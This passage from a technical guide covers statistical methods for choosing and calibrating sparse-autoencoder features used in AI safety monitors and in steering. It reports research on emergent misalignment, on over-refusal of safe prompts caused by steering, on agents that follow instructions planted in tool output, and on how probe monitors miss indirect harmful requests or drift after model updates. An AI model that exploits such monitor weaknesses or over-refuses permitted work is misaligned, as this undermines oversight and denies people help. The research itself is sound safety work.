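Validation can remove false discoveries from a shortlist, but it can't recover real targets that were left off. These losses compound across stages, so if each of three stages keeps 80% of the real targets it receives, only 51% remain at the end.

The ten features from OpenAI's search ranked 10th, 31st, 55th, 89th, 249th, 269th, 274th, 340th, 401st and 573rd by increase in activation. Keeping only the top 100 would have lost six of them. A better first-stage score, such as attribution, may lose fewer targets.

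The direction of the screen also affected which features were found. Wang and colleagues originally ranked features by how much their activation rose. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up post from December 2025, examined the 1,000 features whose activation fell most. Steering with the one that fell furthest realigned the misaligned models more strongly than any other feature. It reduced both misalignment and incoherence to below 1% in every model. GPT-5 described the web text that activates this feature as instructional and explanatory. Two of the ten strongest features in this group ranked 860th and 950th, so there may well be other strong features just beyond the cutoff.

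Many of these protective features did little to misalign the original model when the researchers suppressed them. A search that requires a feature both to induce and to repair misalignment could therefore discard some of the best features for repair. Ustaomeroglu and Qu included features whose activation fell, but the features behind their main results had to show some effect in both directions.

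A longer shortlist misses fewer targets, but the extra features can do harm if no causal test follows. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* steered with between 100 and 1,500 top-ranked features at once. Under every scoring method, results failed to improve steadily as more features were added, because lower-ranked features with weak or opposite effects began to outweigh the useful ones.

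To estimate how many targets the first screen misses, a researcher can put a random sample of rejected features through the later stages. The sample should come mainly from just below the cutoff. If she tests 1,000 of the 2,099,000 rejected features and none passes, about 6,300 of the rejected features (0.3%) could still be ones that would pass. If she instead tests 200 of the 2,000 features ranked just below the cutoff and none passes, she can be 95% confident that no more than about 30 of those 2,000 would have passed.

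## Setting the activation threshold and the strength of the intervention

Corrections and causal tests limit how many wrong features a researcher selects, but she can still use a correct feature at the wrong time. The feature that He and colleagues steered in Qwen3-4B does control refusal, but steering with it also made the model refuse many safe requests. Such errors depend on the activation threshold she sets, above which the feature triggers an alarm or an intervention, and on the strength she chooses for the intervention.

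### Setting a threshold from benign prompts

A false alarm is a benign prompt on which the feature's activation exceeds the threshold. The false-alarm rate is measured only on benign prompts, so the researcher can control it without examples of deception. She runs the model on n benign prompts, records the feature's highest activation on each, and sets the threshold to the highest of these values.

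Suppose an engineer chooses a threshold that none of n benign prompts reaches. Let t be the threshold with a true false-alarm rate of exactly 0.1%. The chosen threshold can have a higher rate only if it is below t, which means all n activations must also fall below t. The chance of this is 0.999^n, which drops below 5% at n = 2,995. Zero firings in about 3,000 benign prompts therefore support a false-alarm rate below 0.1% at 95% confidence.

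With more benign prompts, she can let a few trigger the feature, which lowers the threshold and catches more deception. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives the general rule, which sets the threshold at the r-th highest activation. For 10,000 benign prompts and a rate of 0.1%, r is 5, so four prompts trigger the feature. If she let ten trigger it, exactly 0.1% of her prompts, the true rate would exceed 0.1% more often than not.

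These prompts must not be the ones she used to choose the feature. Suppose 1,000 candidates each exceed their thresholds on 0.2% of benign prompts. If she tests them on 3,000 prompts, two or three will stay below their thresholds on every prompt by luck. A search that favours features with low activation on benign prompts will tend to pick those, and she would then estimate their false-alarm rate at less than half its true value.

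### Counting alarms per answer

Even if a feature rarely fires wrongly on any one token, it can do so in many long answers. If it fires wrongly on one token in 10,000, and tokens are independent, it does so at least once in about 9.5% of 1,000-token answers (1 − 0.9999^1,000). Real tokens are not independent, and if false firings cluster, fewer answers contain one. However the tokens depend on each other, the share can't exceed 10%.

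Adding triggers also raises the overall false-alarm rate. Twenty features with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% each can reach 2% together if their false alarms occur on different prompts. Gao calculates that an agent with a 5% false-alarm rate per step has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm in a task of ten independent steps.

The researcher can avoid these calculations by calibrating on the unit she cares about. If an alarm stops a whole answer, she records one number per benign answer, the feature's highest activation on any token, so her sample size is the number of answers rather than tokens. If any of 20 features can trigger the alarm, she can divide each feature's activation by a provisional threshold fixed on other data and record the largest ratio in each answer. About 3,000 benign answers then support a joint false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Setting a separate limit of 0.005% for each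 feature would require about 60,000 answers to support the same joint rate.

### How many alarms are correct

When harmful prompts are rare, most alarms can be false even if the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is harmful, and the trigger fires on 90% of harmful prompts and 0.1% of benign ones. In a million prompts, it would fire on 90 of the 100 harmful prompts and about 1,000 of the 999,900 benign ones, so only about 8% of its alarms would be correct.

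| False-alarm rate | False alarms per million prompts | Share of alarms that are correct | Benign prompts needed to support the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 47% | 29,956 |

The last column assumes that no benign prompt triggers the feature. The table also assumes a fixed detection rate of 90%, but a higher threshold catches fewer harmful prompts.

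### Detection at a fixed false-alarm rate

Recent measurements suggest that 90% is optimistic. Most of them are of probes, which combine many activations into one score, but a feature's threshold can be set in the same way. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) set monitors' thresholds to flag 1% of 10,000 benign chat prompts, then tested the monitors on 647 harmful requests in indirect, direct and blunt wordings. A linear probe on Gemma-4-31B flagged 94% of the blunt requests and 43% of the indirect ones.

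The model refused most blunt requests but answered 340 of the indirect ones, of which the probe detected only 21%. At that detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate, about 0.2% of alarms would be correct if one prompt in 10,000 were harmful.

AUROC, the usual measure of a monitor's performance, hides this weakness. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. Karne's linear probe had an AUROC of 0.91 on the indirect requests. But AUROC averages performance over all possible thresholds, while an alarm uses only one, usually near the top of the benign scores.

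Gao found a similar gap when locking thresholds before testing. A monitor that combined text and activations to recognise high-stakes inputs had an AUROC of 0.957, but it detected 64% of those inputs at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms. Part of the shortfall came from the small calibration set. With only 69 benign inputs, the rule required setting the threshold at the highest benign score, and the false-alarm rate on test data was 0.7%, far below the 5% limit. More benign data would have allowed a lower threshold.

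In a second test, the monitor had to predict whether an agent would follow malicious instructions planted in a tool's output. One version had an AUROC of 0.92 but detected none of 38 unsafe cases at the 5% setting. The AUROC compares single attempts, but the alarm applied to groups of ten attempts at the same task, so one high-scoring safe attempt per group was enough to raise the threshold. A third test had only 23 independent benign units. The rule needs 29 to support even a 10% rate, so it set no threshold.

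### Choosing the strength

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) describes the usual way of choosing a steering strength as ad hoc tuning. Too little strength leaves the behaviour unchanged, and too much degrades the text.

A common way to set the strength is to limit how much the intervention may damage the model's answers. In their searches for features behind emergent misalignment, both Wang et al. and Ustaomeroglu and Qu gave each feature the strength that had the largest effect while leaving at most 10% of answers incoherent. This makes features comparable, since the same coefficient can have little effect with one feature and badly damage the answers with another.

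*Look Before You Steer* instead tested eight coefficients from 0.25 to 20 and chose the smallest that met its target refusal rate. This is closer to what a deployer wants, because a weaker edit usually has fewer side effects. But the study excluded degenerate answers, which made up about 24% of answers in one layer, before calculating the refusal rate. A coefficient that garbled many answers could therefore still qualify, so researchers who use this rule should also set a limit on incoherent answers.

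*Genesis Steering* (2026) reports both success and degenerate output at six strengths. The table compares two of its steering vectors, which differ in their training examples.

| Strength | Vector A: success | Vector A: degenerate | Vector B: success | Vector B: degenerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| 4 | 17% | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| 6 | 51% | 10% | 53% | 0% |
| 8 | 81% | 34% | 85% | 2% |
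| 10 | 83% | 83% | 91% | 29% |
| 12 | 63% | 99% | 74% | 77% |

The two vectors look almost equally effective at any strength up to 8. But if we allow at most 10% of outputs to be degenerate, the highest usable strength is 6 for A, with 51% success, and 8 for B, with 85% success. Success peaks at strength 10 and then falls, so increasing the strength beyond that can weaken the intended effect as well as damage the text.

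The reported standard errors imply about 100 outputs per setting. If 10 of 100 outputs are degenerate, the true rate could be as high as 16%, so a setting that just meets the budget in the sample may well exceed it in use. Two statistical methods turn such a budget into a guarantee.

### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, show how to keep an average loss below a chosen limit α. The loss must have a known maximum and must never increase as the threshold rises. For an alarm, the loss can be 1 if a benign prompt triggers it and 0 if not. The researcher counts the number K(t) of n benign prompts that trigger at each threshold t, and picks the lowest t for which

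(K(t) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The added 1 allows for the worst case, in which the next prompt also triggers. If the next benign prompt is equally likely to have any rank among all n + 1 prompts, its chance of triggering is at most the left-hand side, which is at most α. With 3,000 prompts and α = 0.1%, at most two prompts may trigger, because 3/3,001 is just under 0.1%.

Conformal risk control limits the false-alarm rate only on average over repeated calibrations, so its guarantee is weaker than the 95% statement above, which allows no triggers among 3,000 prompts. In about 42% of calibrations with 3,000 prompts, the chosen threshold would have an actual false-alarm rate above 0.1%. But conformal risk control needs only 999 benign prompts to support a limit of 0.1%, while the 95% statement needs 2,995. A researcher who calibrates once and then runs the alarm for months probably wants the stronger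 statement.

Conformal risk control has the advantage that the loss can be graded, such as the share of a benign prompt's tokens on which the feature exceeds the threshold. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) uses the method to limit how often a safety filter intervenes on safe prompts. The original rule leaves some of the allowed error unused, and *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) shows how to use it.

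The method can fail badly if the loss rises at some points and falls at others as a setting increases, which may happen with steering strength. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the method to such cases and to choosing several settings at once. The extension requires a stable selection rule, meaning that adding or removing one prompt hardly changes the risk.

### Learn then Test

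An older method handles threshold and strength together without requiring the loss to move in one direction. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat each setting as a hypothesis to test:

1. The researcher lists the settings she would consider, such as five thresholds combined with four strengths.
2. For each of the 20 settings, the null hypothesis is that the setting breaks her limit, for example that more than 10% of steered answers are incoherent.
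3. She tries every setting on calibration prompts and computes a p-value, here the probability of seeing so few incoherent answers if the true rate were 10%.
4. She applies a correction that controls the family-wise error rate, such as Bonferroni, and keeps the settings that pass.
5. She uses whichever of these works best.

With 95% probability, every setting she keeps is within the limit. She can therefore use the same data to pick the most effective one without losing the guarantee. If she has several limits, such as one on incoherence and one on false alarms, a setting must pass the test for each. If no setting passes, she cannot certify any.

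With 20 settings, the Bonferroni correction requires a p-value of at most 0.0025 for each one. If a researcher samples 100 answers per setting, a setting passes only if at most two are incoherent. With 500 answers, up to 31 (6.2%) can be incoherent, so a larger sample lets the researcher use settings closer to the limit on incoherence.

She can avoid the correction by fixing an order in advance, such as weakest strength first, and testing each setting at 0.05 until one fails. A setting then passes with up to four incoherent answers out of 100. In the table above, this rule would stop vector A at strength 4, with 17% success, because the ten degenerate outputs at strength 6 are too many to pass. Vector B would still reach strength 8, with 85% success.

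### Steering only when a gate opens

Conditional steering uses both a threshold and a strength. A gate scores the prompt, and the intervention runs only if the score passes the threshold. In *REINS*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a gate from dictionary features. They averaged each feature's activation over the prompt's tokens and measured how closely the result matched the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts. They chose the threshold that opened the gate for the largest share of harmful prompts while keeping its opening rate on harmless prompts below a fixed limit.

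They tested it on Qwen3.5-4B-Base with harmful requests hidden inside plausible tasks. The side effects in the table are unintended changes to the model's output on prompts outside the safety target.

| Version | Harmful responses | Side effects | MMLU-Pro accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 90.3% | 0% | 50.0% |
| Steering on every prompt | 26.3% | 26.4% | 45.4% |
| Steering with the gate | 26.7% | 0.1% | 49.9% |

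The gate removed nearly all the side effects with almost no loss of safety. The size of this benefit depends on which harmless prompts the researcher tests, because a gate can easily distinguish an exam question from a request for help with a crime. Ding and colleagues also tried safe prompts set in the same contexts as the harmful ones, and the model refused them about as often as it did without steering.

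*PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) focuses on a harder test, which uses benign prompts that resemble harmful ones. For every harmful prompt that a model had answered, the team wrote ten benign neighbours, five that shared the prompt's structure and five that reused its harmful terms. They tested four steering methods, including conditional activation steering (CAST), which applies a refusal direction depending on the pattern of activations on the prompt. Steering could cause severe over-refusal on the neighbours while scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, barely changed. Researchers should therefore include such neighbours in their benign set and report the false-alarm rate on them separately, because they are too rare in ordinary traffic to affect the average.

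Other designs make the decision more gradual. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) leaves the strength unchanged up to a chosen percentile of reference scores, then reduces it to zero as a prompt becomes less like the data behind the steering direction. *GAPS* (2026) also selects which neurons to steer, and edits a neuron only if its current activation fits the undesired concept better than the desired one. In *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), a classifier first checks whether a prompt concerns shutdown. The system then tries up to five strengths and uses the smallest that changes the response enough. Each added choice must also be calibrated, and Learn then Test can calibrate them all if the researcher lists the combinations of settings in advance.

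### When the traffic or the model changes

All these guarantees assume that the calibration prompts represent future ones. Conformal risk control requires exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration prompts and the new prompt together would not change the probability of any result. The 95% rule and Learn then Test make the stronger assumption that all prompts are independent draws from the same source.

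A small change in traffic can push the false-alarm rate well above a tight limit. Suppose 1% of new benign prompts are of a kind missing from the calibration set, such as questions in another language, and the feature fires on all of them. The false-alarm rate would rise from 0.1% to about 1.1%. In Gao's agent test, thresholds meant to allow at most 10% false alarms produced 18.7–20%. Gao estimates that if the calibration and test tasks came from the same distribution, even the smaller overshoot, to 18.7%, would have had only about a 0.2% chance of occurring. The text-only monitor also reached 20%, so the problem was not limited to monitors that use activations.

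If the researcher knows how the mix of prompts has changed, a weighted version of conformal risk control can restore the guarantee by giving more weight to the kinds of calibration prompt that have become more common. It can't correct for kinds of prompt that are missing from the calibration set.

Updating the model changes the activations even if the prompts stay the same. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probes to flag 1% of benign prompts, then replaced the model without changing the probe or threshold. In 18 such comparisons on public models, the false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten and fell by more than half in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC, which measures how well the probe ranks prompts, never moved by more than 0.0058, so checking it alone would have missed the problem.

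Eight of the ten increases came from the first nine comparisons, most of which replaced a base model with its instruction-tuned version, a bigger change than most deployers make. The other nine were mainly updates to models that already followed instructions, and in six of them the false-alarm rate stayed within a factor of two. The drop also occurred in this group, when Mistral-7B-Instruct was updated from version 0.1 to 0.2. False alarms nearly vanished, but the share of harmful prompts detected fell from 74% to 37%. A deployer who monitored only for excess false alarms would have missed this fall in detection.

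Shire and Kim reset the threshold by running stored benign prompts through the updated model, without any new labels. In the nine comparisons from the first group, this brought the average false-alarm rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target.

They also tested a quicker check, which estimates the new rate from the mean and standard deviation of the benign scores. It caught 92% of the damaging changes across the layers they examined. The check assumes the scores follow a bell curve, so it would work poorly for a dictionary feature, whose activations are mostly zero. The researcher can instead count how many stored prompts now exceed the feature's threshold. To find out whether the feature still detects deception, she also has to keep a set of labelled deceptive prompts and run them after each update.

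## How much error different uses can bear

Resetting a threshold or weakening an edit does not help if the feature has nothing to do with the behaviour. No test rules that out completely, so a researcher has to decide how much risk of choosing an unrelated feature she can accept. That depends on how she plans to use the feature, because a wrong choice may waste an afternoon's work or permanently damage a model.

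### The break-even probability

Let π be the probability that a feature is false, B the benefit of acting on a real target, and C the harm of acting on a false one. If she does nothing, she gains nothing, so missing a real target costs her B. Her expected gain from acting is

(1 − π) × B − π × C

which is positive when

π < B / (B + C)

The break-even probability is 80% if the harm is a quarter of the benefit (C = B/4), so she should act even on a feature that is probably false. It falls to 10% if the harm is nine times the benefit (C = 9B).

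She can also test the feature again before deciding. Suppose π is 30% and C = 9B. Acting now would lose 2B on average. A further test that reliably exposed false targets would let her act only on real ones, for an average gain of 0.7B, so the test is worth up to 0.7B. If C = B/4, acting now already gains 0.625B on average, so the same test is worth at most 0.075B.

### The weakest feature on the list

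The π in this rule is the local false discovery rate, the probability that a particular feature is false given its score. The FDR is an average over the whole list, so a list with a low FDR can still include features that she should drop.

Suppose again that she tests 100 features, and 30 of them lower deception by at least 10 percentage points. Eight of 200 matched random controls also do so. Eight in 200 is four in 100, so the estimated FDR is 4/30, or 13%. Now suppose that six of the eight controls and six of the 30 features had effects of only 10 to 12 points. Six in 200 is three in 100, so about three of those six features are probably false.

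| Features | Expected false | Gain if C = B/4 | Gain if C = 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 strongest | 1 (4%) | 22.75B | 14B |
| 6 weakest | 3 (50%) | 2.25B | −24B |
| All 30 | 4 (13%) | 25B | −10B |

If false targets do little harm, she should use all 30. If they do nine times as much harm as a real target does good, she should use only the 24 strongest. (With so few controls passing, her estimates for each group would be rough.)

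Soloff, Xiang and Fithian (2022), in *The edge of discovery*, make the same argument about multiple testing in general. In some of their simulations, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure kept the FDR at 5%, yet the last result it selected was false more than 30% of the time. They also point out that an FDR equal to the break-even probability produces no net gain. With C = 9B, a list of 100 features gains 90B from 90 real ones and loses 90B from ten false ones. The researcher therefore needs an FDR below 10%, but how far below depends on how strong the real targets are, which she doesn't know.

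Their alternative uses the break-even probability directly. With m p-values in increasing order, it selects the k smallest, where k minimises

p_(k) − ℓk/m

and ℓ is the break-even probability. In the heart-attack trial with 15 comparisons, Benjamini–Hochberg at 5% selected four results. Moving the cutoff from the third p-value, 0.0019, to the fourth, 0.0095, would let in 15 × 0.0076 = 0.11 false results on average in return for one more selection. That is more than 0.05, so the new procedure at ℓ = 0.05 stops at three.

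Soloff and colleagues proved that if the tests are independent, the probability that the last selection is false is at most ℓ. In their simulations with correlated tests, the probability exceeded that limit, so the method can guide the selection of overlapping features but doesn't guarantee the limit for them.

### Limits for a list of ten

The break-even rule assumes that gains and losses add up across features, which isn't always true. If one false target would spoil the whole intervention, the researcher should limit the FWER, the chance of any false target. For example, if each of ten targets has an independent 10% chance of being false, there is a 65% chance that at least one is false.

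A third option is to cap the FDP, the actual share of false targets. *Generalizations of the Familywise Error Rate* defines this as keeping the probability that the FDP exceeds a limit γ at or below α. The table shows what each requirement means for a list of ten targets that are independent and equally likely to be false.

| Requirement for the list | Highest chance of being false for each target |
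|---|---|
| FDR of at most 10% | 10% |
| At most a 5% chance that more than two are false | 8.7% |
| At most a 5% chance that more than one is false | 3.7% |
| FWER of at most 5% | 0.5% |

The FDR suits a team that runs many searches and cares about total wasted effort. Someone who will act on a single list has more reason to want a cap on the FDP, especially if her features overlap. Suppose her ten targets are near-duplicates, with a 90% chance that all are real and a 10% chance that all are false. The FDR is still 10%, but one time in ten she acts on a list with no real targets. *An Empirical Bayes Approach to Controlling the False Discovery Exceedance* (2021) recommends a cap when the FDP varies this widely.

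On very short lists, a cap on the share of false targets can be as strict as controlling the FWER. One false target in nine is 11%, so a 10% cap on a list of nine or fewer allows no false targets. On longer lists, the researcher can meet a cap by starting with an FWER method and adding a few features, an approach that *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance* (2016) credits to van der Laan, Dudoit and Pollard. If Holm's method at 5% selects 18 features, she can add the next two. There is at least a 95% chance that none of the 18 is false, in which case at most two of the 20, or 10%, are false.

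A researcher who expects to trim the list by hand can use a more flexible approach, described in *Multiple Testing* (Hemerik, 2026). It gives a lower bound on the number of real targets in each possible subset of the candidates. With high probability all the bounds hold at once, so she can look at the results before choosing a subset, for example by label.

### Five uses compared

The table applies this reasoning to five uses of a feature. The entries are judgements about the typical consequences of errors, not published standards, and a particular project could easily differ.

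| Use | Cost of a false target | Cost of a missed target | Can she undo it? | Error measure that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead for human study | Some hours of work | Possibly high, since nobody may look at it again | Yes, by dropping the lead | A loose FDR, such as 50% |
| Monitoring trigger | False alarms on harmless text | Harmful behaviour goes unnoticed | Yes, by removing the trigger | A moderate FDR, plus a limit on joint false alarms |
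| Steering while the model runs | Side effects with no benefit | Low if another feature works as well | Yes, by switching it off | The local false discovery rate of each feature used |
| Penalty during fine-tuning | Often small, but it can impair learning | High if training can use the missed feature instead | Yes, by training again | A loose FDR or a cap on the FDP |
| Permanent weight edit | Lasting damage to some other ability | Usually low, since she can edit again later | Only if she has kept the old weights, and not for copies already released | FWER |

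A list of leads can be worth testing even if most of them are false. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 101 of the 126 candidates chosen by label failed the steering test. The search was worthwhile if each failure took less than about a quarter of the effort that a working feature was worth. Each failure probably took much less than that, because a steering test needs little computing time.

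A researcher who uses features to trigger a monitor can measure false alarms directly on harmless text, so she is likely to notice a bad feature early. A bad feature can still weaken the monitor by using up part of the permitted false-alarm rate. If she allows alarms on 0.1% of harmless answers and one feature adds false alarms, she must raise the other features' thresholds, so they catch fewer harmful answers. This matters little if an alarm only adds an entry to a log, but more if it blocks a user's answer.

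### What steering costs when it works, and when it doesn't

Steering has side effects even when the chosen feature is a true discovery. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) fixed one refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini at a high activation. They measured refusals on WildGuard, a set of safe and unsafe prompts, and accuracy on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. They also tried a system prompt that told the model to consider safety before answering.

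| Setting | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | MMLU accuracy | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| System prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
| Feature fixed at 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Feature fixed at 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the benchmark answers, so the lost accuracy came from wrong answers. On MMLU, the steered model picked option C far more often than any other. Steering a refusal feature in Llama 3.1 8B had similar side effects, lowering MMLU accuracy from 68% to 59%.

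A false target can do the same damage without the benefit. O'Brien and colleagues also steered Phi-3 Mini with a feature for Western philosophy, which sometimes reduced accuracy more than the refusal feature did. Suppose that steering with a real target brings a gross benefit G and side effects that cost D, and that a false target causes the same side effects. Then B = G − D and C = D, so the break-even probability is

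(G − D) / G = 1 − D/G

If side effects cancel a fifth of the benefit, the researcher can steer with a feature that has up to an 80% chance of being a false discovery. If they cancel nine-tenths, the limit is 10%. The researcher should measure the benefit against the best alternative, such as the system prompt, which raised refusals of unsafe prompts by 11 points and lowered MMLU accuracy by less than one point.

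Some false targets do much less harm. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three models and had another model score the answers for 67 behaviours on a four-point scale. They built each steering direction from contrasting prompts instead of taking it from a dictionary. Steering one behaviour changed 22 to 33 others on average, after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction at 5%, and the median change was 0.20 to 0.25 points. Random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points.

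A falsely selected dictionary feature is probably more like the philosophy feature than like a random direction, because most searches favour features that are active on the test prompts. It may well control something other than the intended behaviour. The person steering is also likely to steer harder with it, since they will see no effect at low strengths.

D is hard to measure because the damage may appear somewhere nobody tested. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, set limits on how much steering could reduce accuracy on three benchmarks, including MMLU. For each of the 56 combinations of seven behaviours, four models and two steering directions, Raj chose the strength with the largest effect within those limits, then tested it on held-out questions.

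| Permitted loss of accuracy | Combinations with a usable strength | Passed on held-out data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 (38%) |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 (73%) |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 (77%) |

To pass, a setting had to change the behaviour in the intended direction and stay within the limit even at the pessimistic end of a confidence interval. Some failures under the one-point limit may therefore reflect small samples rather than real damage. But under the three-point limit, accuracy on GSM8K, which was not one of the three benchmarks, fell by about 10 points on average. Raj used 64 GSM8K questions per setting, and only 14 of the 56 individual falls were statistically clear, so the average is more informative than any single result.

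Ong and colleagues offer some help in deciding what to measure. Using only runs of the unsteered model, they predicted whether steering would raise or lower a behaviour, and were right for 68–78% of the side effects they had flagged as major. Similarity between steering directions predicted side effects poorly. For example, a direction that had little in common with the refusal direction could still change refusals.

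### When a missed feature matters more

Penalties during fine-tuning have the opposite problem, because training keeps looking for ways to reduce its loss. The 20 features that Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalised kept misalignment low for one pass through the training data. After two passes at a penalty strength of 3,000, about 32% of answers to the held-out prompts were misaligned, not far below the 40% they saw after one pass with no penalty. (The longer runs used a different learning-rate schedule, so the comparison is approximate.)

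The penalty stayed near zero throughout, so the model had not reactivated the blocked features. Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested whether the layers after layer 20, the penalised layer, had learned to work around the penalty. They froze those later layers, and misalignment still returned. Then, for each word the model wrote, they replaced its layer-20 activations with those of the original model. This eliminated misalignment without making the answers incoherent, so the cause lay at or before layer 20.

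A new search in the same layer found 20 other features that could steer the model. Their average steering score was 14%, compared with 24% for the original 20. The score adds the misalignment a feature induces to the misalignment it repairs. Penalising a combined set of 100 features kept misalignment consistently lower over several passes.

This is good evidence that the first list left out features, or other directions in layer 20, that training could use. It is weaker evidence that the new features were responsible, because the combined set was five times as large as the original, and Ustaomeroglu and Qu had already found that larger sets generally suppress misalignment more. Comparing the combined set with 100 features from the original search alone would separate the effect of the new features from the effect of set size.

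Whichever is right, missing a target is a serious error here. Suppose a penalty works only if it covers all ten features that training could use. If the search finds each one independently with a probability of 80%, it finds all ten only 11% of the time. At 95%, it finds all ten 60% of the time, an improvement that could justify accepting quite a few false targets. A false target does little harm if it never triggers the penalty. But in Ustaomeroglu and Qu's tests, very large sets tended to make the model worse at the task it was training on, and combining a large set with a strong penalty could destabilise training. A long list therefore calls for a weaker penalty.

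The result also suggests that features penalized during training should not also be used to monitor for misalignment. The blocked features' activations stayed low on the training data while misalignment returned, so a monitor that relied on them might have missed it.

Permanent weight edits need the most caution, although this too is reasoning and not a measured result. An edit that removes a feature's direction from the weights affects every prompt, including kinds nobody tested. Ronge and colleagues conclude that current feature methods are often not reliable enough for safety-critical uses. A developer can usually steer with the feature for a few weeks first and edit the weights only if no problems appear. Waiting does little harm in that case, which is a good reason to insist on a low FWER.

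### The threshold in genetics

Genetics has a fixed convention for a similar problem. A genome-wide association study tests millions of common gene variants for a link with a trait, and researchers usually accept a link only if its p-value is below 5 × 10⁻⁸. This threshold is a Bonferroni correction, 0.05 divided by one million tests. *Genome-Wide Association Studies of Hypertension* credits the threshold to Risch and Merikangas and calls it conservative, because neighbouring variants carry so much of the same information that about half a million can cover the genome.

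According to Chen, Boehnke and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the genome-wide significance threshold for common variant GWAS*, researchers adopted the strict threshold because earlier studies of individual genes had produced many false positives. It made results far more reproducible, but it also caused studies to miss many real links. Chen's team simulated the effect of relaxing it. The table shows the share of false results among the extra regions of the genome that each step would add.

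| Trait | People in study | False among those added, 5 × 10⁻⁸ to 5 × 10⁻⁷ | False among those added, 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 133,653 | 7% | 16% |
| Body mass index | 123,865 | 10% | 21% |
| LDL cholesterol | 19,840 | 13% | 42% |
| HDL cholesterol | 19,840 | 17% | 40% |
| Triglycerides | 19,840 | 23% | 53% |

These figures describe the marginal results, so the break-even rule applies to them. A researcher with a break-even probability of 10% could relax the threshold to 5 × 10⁻⁷ for height and, just barely, for body mass index, but not for the other three traits. With a break-even probability of 80%, she could accept both steps for all five. Chen and colleagues similarly recommend the strict threshold before expensive follow-up, such as breeding animal models, and a threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁷ or an FDR of 5% for cheaper work in large studies, such as looking for patterns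 across many genes.

A researcher choosing features can use this reasoning more easily than the number. Geneticists all study the same genome, so they can agree on roughly how many independent tests it contains. Feature dictionaries vary in size even for the same layer of the same model, so the Bonferroni threshold varies too, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ for 2.1 million features to 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ for 34 million.

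The share of false results can also vary under the same p-value threshold. In the simulations for body mass index, 1.6% of the regions that passed a threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸ were false with a sample of 123,865 people, but 17% were false with 8,816. Following up a result can also take longer in genetics. A geneticist may need years to work out what a variant does, whereas a researcher with access to a model can usually steer or ablate a feature the same day.
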